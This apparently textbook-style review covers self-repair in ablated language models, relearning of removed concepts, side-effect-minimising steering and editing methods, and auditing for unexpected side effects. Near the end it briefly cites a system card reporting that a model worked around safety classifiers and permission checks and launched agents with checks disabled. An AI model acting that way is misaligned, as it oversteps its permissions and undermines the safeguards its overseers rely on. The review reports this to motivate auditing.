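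Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.5. The self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 logits. If no other logits change, the odds of the right answer against any rival fall by a factor of 1.6, compared with 7.4 without self-repair.

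Two different mechanisms can produce these numbers. Later heads may take over the removed head's function (backup), or later components that were partly canceling its output may stop doing so (erasure).

| Case | Removed head | Later components | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backup, before removal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup, after removal | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Erasure, before removal | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
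| Erasure, after removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total effect is −0.5 and the self-repair is 1.5 in both cases. With erasure, however, nothing has replaced the head, whose net contribution was only 0.5 before the removal.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, after "When Mary and John went shopping, John handed a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Three *name mover* heads copy that name to the output. To remove them, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names, which kept the grammatical information but removed the information about which name was right.

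The gap between the logits of the two names shrank by only 5%, because other heads began supplying the right name. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Four resembled the original name movers, and the others copied names less selectively. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout produced the backups, since a model that loses random parts during training has to learn to work without them.

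McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind that was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not depend on dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts and *resample ablation*, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different text. When they removed a whole attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Closer to the output, most of the compensation came from feed-forward layers. These layers normally lower the logit of the leading token, and they lowered it less after the removal.

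Rushing and Nanda then removed single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models and measured the effects on ordinary text. Later layers compensated for many heads in the second half of the network, but the compensation was incomplete on average and very erratic. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and more than make up for the head's lost contribution on another.

They traced part of it to normalization. Before computing the logits, a model divides the final state by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so dividing by the smaller number S′ magnifies everything that remains. If no later head or neuron responds, the logit changes by

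Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the right answer has a logit of 10, the head contributed 2, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 1.84 instead of 2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

Erasure explains more of the compensation, and a few neurons often account for much of it. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons vary from prompt to prompt, so they are hard to find in advance.

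### Compensation that exists before the removal

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. They say the components that seem to compensate for a removed part were already opposing it, and that removing the part only releases that opposition.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons by degrees, using pairs of statements that differed only in whether they were true. At a dose λ of 1, a neuron keeps its normal activation. At −1, it gets its activation from the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between the two. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the verdict roughly followed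 a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

For one late neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, "own" is about −1.8 and γ is about −1.2. The neuron therefore lowers the margin of the correct verdict by 3.0 logits in the normal model, by 1.8 at the halfway point, where the signal disappears, and by 0.6 when the signal is fully reversed. Its contribution rises by 1.2 logits when the signal disappears, so it looks like a backup even though it still opposes the correct verdict.

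Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, and 68 responded reliably to the dose. Of these, 52 were counterweights like this neuron, with a negative γ, and 16 passed the signal on. The proportions may differ elsewhere in the models, because the team chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The measured responses were gradual, although a slightly curved line fitted the intermediate doses better than a straight one. A reserve that switched on only after a failure should instead do nothing at first and then respond suddenly.

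Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the name movers in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far was a head that suppresses names the model is about to predict, with a γ of −0.89. Five of the seven were backup heads, and their combined γ was about a third of that.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) attributes a larger role to the backup heads. When all three name movers were removed, the backup heads' contribution rose to 1.68, compared with 0.39 for the remaining heads. The paper describes the backups as recruited by the removal, but their response grew as more name movers were removed, which would also fit a fixed opposition. The studies may disagree about which heads matter most because this one removed three heads completely, while the other reversed the signal in two.

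*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that even without an intervention, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The cosine between neighboring layers' contributions averages about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors with the same number of dimensions are typically within about 0.016 of zero. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer's contribution pointed in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network.

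This pattern develops during pretraining, perhaps because one layer adds several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context. It doesn't occur in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there. It may help explain why steering often has to be strong, since the correction starts to weaken only once a layer's output has more than doubled. If so, compensation leads developers to use the strengths at which side effects grow fastest.

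Redundancy may also be a general product of training. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, for data with a hierarchical structure, gradient descent spreads predictive power over several components, so that others can compensate for the loss of one. Biologists call a similar arrangement, in which different structures can do the same job, degeneracy. But not every function appears to have a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the circuit for animacy (whether something is alive) from four models and then searching for a replacement with the same method. The search found no compact replacement, though it could have missed one spread thinly over many components.

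A counterweight's release resembles the feedback in BRAF-mutant tumors, where falling ERK activity leaves the receptors above it less inhibited. The tumor's feedback acts on the start of the signaling chain and raises ERK activity again within hours. In a model, later layers can't change what an earlier layer has written during the same forward pass, so they can only offset what is missing. With frozen weights and the same input, the compensation is also exactly the same no matter how many times the head is removed.

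### How much the type of ablation matters

Removing a head can put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, so its response may not reflect how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda raise this objection to their own results. In Pythia-160M, only normalization comes after the last attention layer and could respond to a change there. Yet setting one head in that layer to zero could raise the logit of the right token, even on tokens where the head had been helping.

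On the dose scale from Ahmad and colleagues, setting a neuron to zero can be an extreme intervention. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. The halfway point is 4, so setting the neuron to 0 corresponds to λ = −4, four times as far from the halfway point as the false statement's own value. Replacing the activation with its average over all statements can also be extreme. If the two activations are 4.6 and 4.4 and the average is 4, the replacement gives λ = −5. In GPT-2 small, using averages put one name mover outside its natural range for 40% of sentence pairs, and another for only 8%.

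The share of self-repair that comes from normalization also seems to depend on the method. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, probably because swapping in a natural activation doesn't necessarily shorten the final state. Other kinds of compensation are harder to dismiss as artifacts, because the counterweights respond to doses within the natural range and neighboring layers correct each other without any intervention. Self-repair is therefore probably real in most of these cases, but the name "repair" is misleading because the effect is often a by-product of ordinary computation.

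### When removing a part has little effect

Removing a head may barely change the output because the head does nothing, because later components normally cancel its effect, or because other components compensate when it is gone. McGrath and colleagues warn that removing the more important components may do the least damage.

Removing several parts together can show whether one compensates for another. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two attention heads in Pythia-14M that help the model distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. After 2,000 training steps, removing both did much more damage than removing either one. By the end of training, removing one particular head did nearly as much damage as removing both. Whether a head seems dispensable can therefore depend on when in training it is tested. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses joint removal to search for other heads. It removes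 the known heads first, then ranks the rest by how much additional damage their removal does.

A researcher can also corrupt the input and restore one component at a time, as in causal tracing. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring either one has a measurable effect, even though removing only one does not.

Self-repair is less of a problem for finding the main parts of a circuit than for deleting a part that seems useless. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when the model compensates for part of their loss. But a part that seems useless could be a backup for another component, and if a developer deletes it, a later change to that component would do more damage than expected. A possible example is the Qwen model that could still write a soup recipe with any one of three features missing,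 but not with all three missing.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

When a model writes an answer, each token it produces becomes part of its input, creating a feedback loop that a single forward pass lacks. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that models occasionally recover from steering through this loop.

In one experiment, five models answered 38 practical questions while being steered toward unrelated SAE features. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered toward a feature for body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

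Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of its steered answers, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. These figures cover only explicit restarts, so recovery without an explicit restart could be more common.

Reading off-topic text is evidently enough to trigger a correction, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering, so steering seems to make a correction less likely to succeed.

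It is less clear what keeps a steered answer on topic after a restart. McKenzie and colleagues scored three kinds of text written under steering:

| Text | Relevance score |
| --- | --- |
| Written from scratch | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| Text after a natural restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from internal mechanisms or from selection, because the natural restarts came from answers that had recovered, while the continuations were not chosen for their success. Some internal features contribute to recovery. Switching off 26 SAE features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features did not. But this mainly made restarts rarer, so it doesn't show what keeps an answer on topic after a restart.

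An instruction to get back on track after going off topic raised the recovery rate to 14.8%. Such recovery could protect a model against an attacker who steers it, but it could equally weaken steering that a developer uses for safety. The adaptation exists only in the text of the answer, so a model with frozen weights doesn't carry it into the next conversation, unlike a patient's body, which can stay adapted to a drug between doses.

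### Relearning a removed concept

Further training can produce more lasting compensation. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied small models trained to find the names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names than to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the original task.

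When Lo and colleagues removed neurons from DistilBERT, its F1 score, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score was back at 0.915. The neurons that took over the concept had often responded to related words before, and many were in earlier layers than the removed ones. A developer who checked only the original neurons could miss the concept's return.

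Removing half of a model's neurons is a severe test of relearning, but the retraining data made recovery easier because it contained labeled place names, which taught the removed concept directly. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a concept would return during training on something else. In another model, DistilGPT2, removing the supposed concept neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking evidently did not find the most important neurons in that model. Both versions fully recovered after retraining, so relearning doesn't seem to depend on which neurons are missing.

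Of the three kinds of compensation, only relearning resembles acquired resistance to a cancer drug. A tumor becomes resistant over months as cells with protective mutations survive treatment and multiply. Retraining likewise favors changes that restore performance, although it adjusts one set of weights instead of selecting among many cells. A tumor can evolve throughout treatment, but an ablated model can relearn only if someone trains it again, because ordinary use doesn't change its weights. The time to test for the removed concept is therefore after each new round of training.

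## Interventions designed to spare the rest of the model

Most of the researchers discussed so far chose an intervention for its effect on the target and measured the side effects afterwards. Researchers using network-aware methods instead look for the change that disturbs other features least, forbid changes to protected facts, set explicit limits on the damage, or intervene only on inputs that need it. Some evidence supports each approach, but the gains over simpler methods are often small, and later tests have cast doubt on the original explanation for one of the best-known methods.

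### The least disruptive push

If a model's features were spread evenly over all directions, plain addition of a steering vector would already do the least total damage for a given effect on the target. Real features cluster, so a different push may do less. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat the choice of push as an optimization problem. Their method, COAST, replaces the state h with the state x that minimizes

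(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to d·x = c and ‖x‖ = 1

Here d is the target direction and c is the required alignment with it. All three vectors have length one, and COAST restores the state's original length afterwards. The matrix Σ sets the penalty for moving in each direction. If Σ is the average of ffᵀ over all the other features f, the objective is the average squared change in their readouts.

The condition on length rules out a simple formula for x. Without that condition, the best change is

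x − h = aΣ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

where a is the required change along d. The cost is a²/(dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the target direction is d = (1, 0), the required change is 1, and

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The 0.8 means that most other features have the same sign on both coordinates. Plain addition makes the change (1, 0), which gives a disturbance of 1. The formula makes the change (1, −0.8), which moves the target just as far but lowers the disturbance to 0.36, because the −0.8 along the second coordinate cancels most of the effect on typical features.

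This also changes how far other features move. A feature along (0.71, 0.71), where Σ puts most of its weight, moves by 0.14 instead of 0.71, but a feature along (0.71, −0.71), where Σ puts little weight, moves by 1.27 instead of 0.71.

The result therefore depends on Σ, but nobody has the full list of features needed to compute it. A sparse autoencoder could supply an approximate list, but a developer would need a good one for every layer. Nguyen and colleagues instead average hhᵀ over the model's states on 100,000 tokens of web text. This average reflects the directions the states usually occupy, which may differ from the directions that matter most. For example, a feature that is active only in a rare emergency could be important but get almost no weight.

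Pushing along rarely used directions also produces unusual states. In the example, if Σ describes ordinary states, their two coordinates tend to agree, but the change (1, −0.8) moves them in opposite directions. Measured by Mahalanobis distance, that change is about 1.7 times as unusual as plain addition. Later layers may respond unpredictably to such states, and the objective doesn't include this risk.

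Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and measured accuracy on six sets of 100 questions. At the same level of steering success, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than plain addition. It also had up to 30% more steering success than Angular Steering, which rotates the state within a fixed plane. The table compares COAST with Slerp, a simpler method that rotates the state straight toward d and ignores Σ. The figures are averages over the whole range of steering strengths.

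| Model | Steering success, Slerp | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Most of these differences are negligible, so the large gains over plain addition probably come from what COAST and Slerp share. Both preserve the length of the state, and in these experiments both adjusted the required alignment based on how strongly each token already expressed the feature.

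Σ's effect may also have been limited because Nguyen and colleagues, to save time, took only one step from the Slerp solution toward the optimum. If the constraints are ignored, that step shrinks the disturbance by about 60% in the direction with the largest weight, but by only 0.6% in a direction with a hundredth of that weight. Their proof that COAST reaches the best solution assumes that it keeps taking steps. More steps might widen the gap between the two methods, but they would also slow generation further, and one step already reduces the model's speed by 1–4%.

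In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between the damage score and accuracy was below −0.9 on all six question sets, which Nguyen and colleagues take as support for the score. But stronger steering raises the score and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the intervention's size would give a similar correlation. Comparing different interventions of the same size would show whether Σ helps the score predict accuracy.

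### Forbidding changes to protected facts

A ROME edit limits the average leakage onto other facts but doesn't prevent it. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule it out. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀, then compute a projection P that removes every direction those keys use, so that PK₀ = 0. Multiplying the edit by P gives

(W + ΔW P)K₀ = WK₀

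The layer then returns the same values for the protected facts, however large the edit is.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a ROME edit at the key (0.6, 0.8) passed 10% of its effect to the key (1, 0) and 118% to the key (0, 1). Protecting (1, 0) with a projection reduces its share to zero, but the edit can then act only through the second coordinate, so the share of (0, 1) rises to 125%. If the edited key were (0.98, 0.2), which lies almost entirely along the protected direction, the share of (0, 1) would be 500%.

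AlphaEdit also penalizes large edits, so in that last case it would write only part of the new fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) likewise points out that the projection weakens an edit whose key lies largely in the protected directions.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original experiments with the published code. The table shows the original and reproduced results for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits from CounterFact, made in batches of 100.

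| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it in reworded prompts | Nearby subjects still correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| AlphaEdit, repeated by Suresh and Hariharan | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |

AlphaEdit was far better than MEMIT, and Fang and colleagues found that the model kept its general skills through 3,000 edits. But the model's score on nearby subjects fell by more than 20 points, partly because AlphaEdit guarantees to preserve only the sampled facts.

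The guarantee is also only approximate for those facts. Ordinary keys use every direction at least a little, so an exact projection would block every edit. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if the protected keys use it less than a small cutoff. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured how far the protected values moved over 2,000 edits. The movement grew steadily and was often larger than with MEMIT, which penalizes such changes but doesn't forbid them.

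A more basic objection is that AlphaEdit's projection may hardly matter. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that, at the default cutoff, the projection for Llama 3 8B removes only a few dozen directions. Switching it off barely changed the results in most of the settings they tried. Changing the penalty on the size of the edit had a large effect, and the model collapsed when the penalty was too weak. A stricter projection preserved nearby facts better but made the edits fail more often, presumably because the removed directions also carried information that the edits needed.

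These results are consistent if the projection removes only the few most heavily used directions, because the edit can then still change protected facts through all the others. In that case, AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT has to come from something other than the projection. AlphaEdit's formula also replaces MEMIT's penalty on changes to the protected keys with a uniform penalty on the size of the edit.

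Both groups of critics propose replacements. Liu and colleagues put the penalty on protected keys back, add the keys of earlier edits to the protected set, and update the projection every 1,000 edits. They report that this still works after 10,000 edits, when most other methods have failed. Yang and colleagues drop the projection and charge for each changed weight separately:

penalty = λ Σ F_ij(ΔW_ij)²

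F_ij is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to weight ij, measured on 1,000 MMLU questions. Changes to weights that the model's answers depend on are therefore penalized more heavily, while insensitive weights remain available for new facts. In tests on Llama 3 8B, this modestly raised the score on nearby subjects, from 73.3% with AlphaEdit to 75.7%, and the edits were equally successful.

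AlphaEdit's protection also depends on the number of edits and the model architecture. In tests by Suresh and Hariharan, edit success was below 50% in all four models after 5,000 edits, but in GPT-J it recovered to 97.8% after 10,000. The recovery is odd enough to suggest a fault in the evaluation, and they leave the question open. The decline in Llama 3 8B's general ability is clearer, as its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

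The method also failed on Gemma 2 2B, where only 45% of edits succeeded. That model rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the stream, which may break AlphaEdit's assumption that an edit passes into the stream unchanged. It also failed on Phi-3, but the unedited Phi-3 barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on the same test, so that result is weak evidence about editing.

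### Several sites under explicit limits

A developer can also spread an intervention over several sites, as a multi-target drug spreads its action over several proteins, and set limits that the whole combination has to meet. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Xizhe Zhang describes such a method. A candidate is a place in the model, such as the output of one attention head at one token, together with a direction in which to push it. The method estimates the effect of every candidate from gradients, selects a few, adjusts their strengths jointly, and tests the combination in the real model. The combination earns a certificate if it meets three conditions:

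- **Target:** ‖q − F‖ / ‖q‖ ≤ ε, where q is the wanted change in the output and F is the change achieved.
- **Side effects:** the average shift in the model's outputs on a separate set of prompts is at most δ.
- **Energy:** the average squared size of the pushes is at most κ.

The certificate clearly defines a network-aware intervention, but the main experiments don't apply it. The runs on multiple-choice questions and refusal used at most eight candidates, with no penalty on side effects and no limit on energy. Zhang then ran six tests on the results. The table totals the runs for three ways of selecting candidates. In every row except the last two, which cover refusal and multiple choice respectively, the directions come from the same pair of prompts used to test the intervention.

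| Test | Question | Multiple choice | Refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reachability | Does the standard dose produce the wanted output? | In every run with two of the three selection methods | 0 of 24 runs |
| Reversal | Does the opposite push undo the behavior? | 44 of 48 runs | 0 of 24 runs |
| Dose response | Does the effect rise steadily with the dose? | 25 of 48 runs | 24 of 24 runs |
| Feedback | Can a controller hit chosen targets by adjusting the dose? | 262 of 288 targets | 54 of 120 targets, 30 of them met before steering |
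| Preservation | Do outputs on 32 unrelated prompts stay almost the same? | 0 of 48 runs | 4 of 24 runs, using averaged directions |
| Reuse | Does the intervention work on new prompts? | About 99% of the effect if the strengths are refitted, 2% if everything stays fixed | – |

The refusal results show why a clean dose-response curve is weak evidence of control. All 24 curves in the table, and another 24 with averaged directions, rose with every increase in dose, yet no run passed the reversal test. A very weak effect can produce both results. Suppose the output measure has to rise from 0 to 10, and each unit of dose adds 1. Doses of 1, 2 and 3 give a perfectly ordered curve, but a one-unit push in the opposite direction lowers an input that starts at 10 only to 9. Failing the reversal test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that refusal is easier to raise than to lower.

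The success on multiple-choice questions has limited practical use, because computing a direction from the tested pair requires a second prompt on which the model already gives the wanted output. A developer could reuse directions averaged over training examples, but no run with those directions reached its target.

The side effects were also large. Zhang measured them with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical, and set the limit at 0.001. On multiple choice, the averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.58, more than a hundred times the limit. These runs did not enforce the certificate's limits, so they show how much an unconstrained intervention can disturb a model's predictions. The obvious next experiment is to repeat them with the limits enforced.

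### Steering only when a condition holds

To keep a refusal vector from blocking harmless requests as well, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a second vector, c, that decides whether the first one applies. Leaving out a further transformation that they use in practice, their method, CAST, is

h′ = h + αv if |cos(h, c)| > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

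To find c for harmful requests, they generated 4,050 of them in 45 categories, paired each with a harmless instruction, and took the main axis of variation between the two sets of activations. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two sets. Once the condition is met, the method adds the steering vector to the model's activations for the rest of the answer. Developers can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and adult content, or reverse one so that a legal assistant refuses everything except legal questions.

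In one example, a small Qwen model steered with the plain refusal vector refused to name two countries that use the euro. With CAST it answered, though it listed the European Union as one of them. That mistake came from the unsteered model, because CAST's condition was not met and the hidden state was left unchanged.

A condition changes how often side effects occur, but not what the steering vector does when it is applied. If the condition holds for 2% of harmless prompts, those prompts are steered at full strength, with all the side effects, and the other 98% are unaffected. A harmful request that doesn't resemble the examples used to derive c isn't steered at all.

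*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) later compared conditional and unconditional steering against toxic text in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen-3-1.7B. Besides CAST, it tested DSAS, which uses a probe to scale the steering strength to the amount of toxicity detected. At the same level of toxicity, both methods left the models better at predicting sentences from Wikipedia than unconditional steering did. In Qwen, however, all the methods had similar effects on MMLU scores.

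The Wikipedia test favors conditional methods because encyclopedia text should rarely trigger a condition for toxicity. It shows that these methods leave ordinary text alone, as intended, but it doesn't measure how steering affects answer quality when the condition is met.

Fereidouni and colleagues then made steering more selective by also choosing which coordinates of the residual stream to push. Their method pushes a coordinate only if its values clearly differ between toxic and non-toxic examples, and only while its current value looks more like the toxic ones. For example, if a coordinate averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with the same spread, the method pushes it only when it is above 1. Under a fixed limit on lost capability, DSAS alone cut the share of toxic continuations in Gemma from 6.5% to 3.5%, and adding these two rules cut it to 0.5%. This is a larger improvement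 than COAST showed over Slerp, and it comes from a much simpler idea.

A condition can also set the direction of steering. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) deals with models that judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. Conditional steering was applied in one direction when the activations suggested a valid argument and in the other when they suggested an invalid one. A variant of CAST raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 15 percentage points. But a condition that separates valid arguments from invalid ones already answers the question. The steering may mainly pass on information that the model had but wasn't using, so the gain is weak evidence that conditions would help as much on other tasks.

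### Damage outside the measurements

These methods protect only what someone has measured. COAST spares the directions that are common in a sample of web text, AlphaEdit spares the keys of facts from Wikipedia, and FisherEdit spares the weights that matter for MMLU questions. Zhang's certificate covers the prompts the developer lists, and a condition vector reflects the examples used to build it.

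An optimized intervention can make unmeasured damage worse. In the two-dimensional example, COAST's optimum reduces the change in the common feature from 0.71 to 0.14 but increases the change in the rare one from 0.71 to 1.27. Likewise, protecting one key from an edit raises the share that reaches the unprotected key. The objective doesn't penalize damage it leaves out, so an optimizer will use those directions whenever they help. An unoptimized push has no tendency to shift damage into unmeasured directions.

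How serious this is depends on how well the measurements represent the rest of the model's behavior. FisherEdit's results are somewhat encouraging, since it used MMLU questions to decide which weights to protect and still improved the score on unrelated facts from CounterFact. But in Raj's experiments, protecting three multiple-choice benchmarks did not prevent a drop in grade-school math. Suresh and Hariharan also found that Llama 3 8B became worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones after about 5,000 AlphaEdit edits, a change that the method's original tests could not have detected. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of the optimization and using them only to judge the result.

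### Training models with separable parts

Developers who train their own models can try to make the parts easier to separate from the start. *Gradient routing*, a method that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls which weights learn from which data. During training, a mask can block the updates from selected texts, such as those on virology, everywhere except in a reserved part of the network. Deleting that part afterwards should remove the knowledge and little else. Developers don't have to label every relevant text, because the reserved part also tends to absorb related knowledge from unlabeled texts.

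In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took a more general approach by training *weight-sparse transformers*, small models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. The circuits they found for simple programming tasks were much smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. With fewer connections, a researcher can more easily trace what depends on a given part before changing it. However, sparse models need far more computation to reach the same ability, and it is unclear whether the approach can work for the largest models.

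Neither method removes downstream effects. If a model's knowledge of vaccines draws on its knowledge of viruses, deleting what it knows about viruses will harm what it knows about vaccines, even if training separated the two well. Gradient routing also requires the developer to decide before training what someone may later want to remove. Still, both methods change the model so that a targeted intervention is more likely to stay local. Medicine has no equivalent, because a drug developer can change the molecule, the dose or the target, but not the connections within the body.

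## Checking the whole model after an intervention

A network-aware method protects only what its designer chose to measure, so a developer still has to check for damage elsewhere. No audit can cover every possible prompt and response. Judging by the failures described so far, a thorough audit would test long written answers as well as multiple-choice questions, several strengths and combinations of interventions, languages other than English, and both the facts that should have changed and those that should not have. It would also have to catch changes that nobody predicted.

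Developers can run the same tests before and after the intervention, look for systematic differences in the model's answers, or compare its internal states. They have a great advantage over drug developers because they can copy the model, change one copy, give both the same prompts, and repeat this thousands of times. If the weights are frozen, earlier tests don't change either copy.

### Fixed test panels

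Before testing a new drug in people, companies usually check whether it binds any of several dozen proteins through which earlier drugs have caused harm. In 2012, scientists from four large drug companies recommended checking at least 44. One of these is hERG, a channel that carries potassium out of heart cells. Blocking it can cause a fatal irregular heartbeat, and regulators expect developers to test for this.

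Such a panel is possible because patients have largely the same proteins. Features differ between language models, so a shared panel for models has to test behaviors instead of internal parts. Behavioral tests can also detect both downstream and off-target effects, while a binding test detects only direct contact.

Researchers don't appear to have agreed on a panel of measures for language models. SteeringSafety, with its 18 datasets, is probably the closest candidate. But its measures overlap only partly with the 67 behaviors that Ong and colleagues scored and the 11 side effects that Yang and colleagues averaged, so results are hard to compare between studies.

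FaithSteer-BENCH, from Ding and colleagues, reaches a verdict on each steering method by running three tests at a fixed strength for that method, with thresholds set in advance. The first tests whether steering reliably changes the target behavior, and the second tests whether the model keeps its scores on four general benchmarks. The third tests whether the effect survives when the prompt assigns the model a role, uses a different template or language, or is encoded.

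The difference-of-means vector that reduced hallucination in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.59 to 0.78. When the steered model was also assigned a role, the average was only 0.67, so more than half of the gain disappeared. The role may have made the unsteered model less accurate too, in which case the vector lost less of its effect than these figures suggest.

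### False alarms and rare behaviors

A larger panel of tests finds more side effects but also produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 behaviors that an intervention doesn't affect, and reports any change so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. About 50 will seem to have changed. If the intervention really changes 20 other behaviors and the developer detects them all, about 50 of the 70 reported changes are still false.

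The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, the threshold becomes 0.005%, which almost eliminates false alarms but also hides many real effects. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It ranks the p-values (the probabilities that chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed) from smallest to largest, and finds the last one that satisfies

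p_i ≤ (i/M) × q

Here i is the rank, M is the number of tests and q is the tolerated share of false discoveries. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as discoveries. With 135 tests and q = 5%, if there is only one discovery, its p-value must be at most 0.0004, but if there are 41, the largest p-value among them can be as high as 0.015. On average, no more than about 5% of the discoveries should be false.

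Rare behaviors are a separate problem that no correction solves. If a behavior appears once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no examples (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 30,000 answers.

Showing that an intervention made the behavior more common takes even more answers. Suppose the rate triples from 1 to 3 in 10,000. In 30,000 answers from the model before the intervention and 30,000 after it, the developer would expect 3 cases and 9 cases respectively. If the intervention had no effect, 12 cases would still split at least that unevenly, with more after the intervention, about 7% of the time.

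Small tests can miss rare behaviors that matter in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks. In very rare cases, the model also launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These behaviors appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, so a test with 1,000 prompts would probably have missed them. Similarly, drug regulators keep collecting reports after a drug reaches the market because trials with a few thousand patients can't reliably reveal side effects that occur once in 10,000.

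### An automated search for side effects

To find changes that no panel covers, a developer can let another model look for them. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a way to do this while controlling false discoveries:

1. Sort the prompts into groups on related subjects, and have the original and the changed model answer them.
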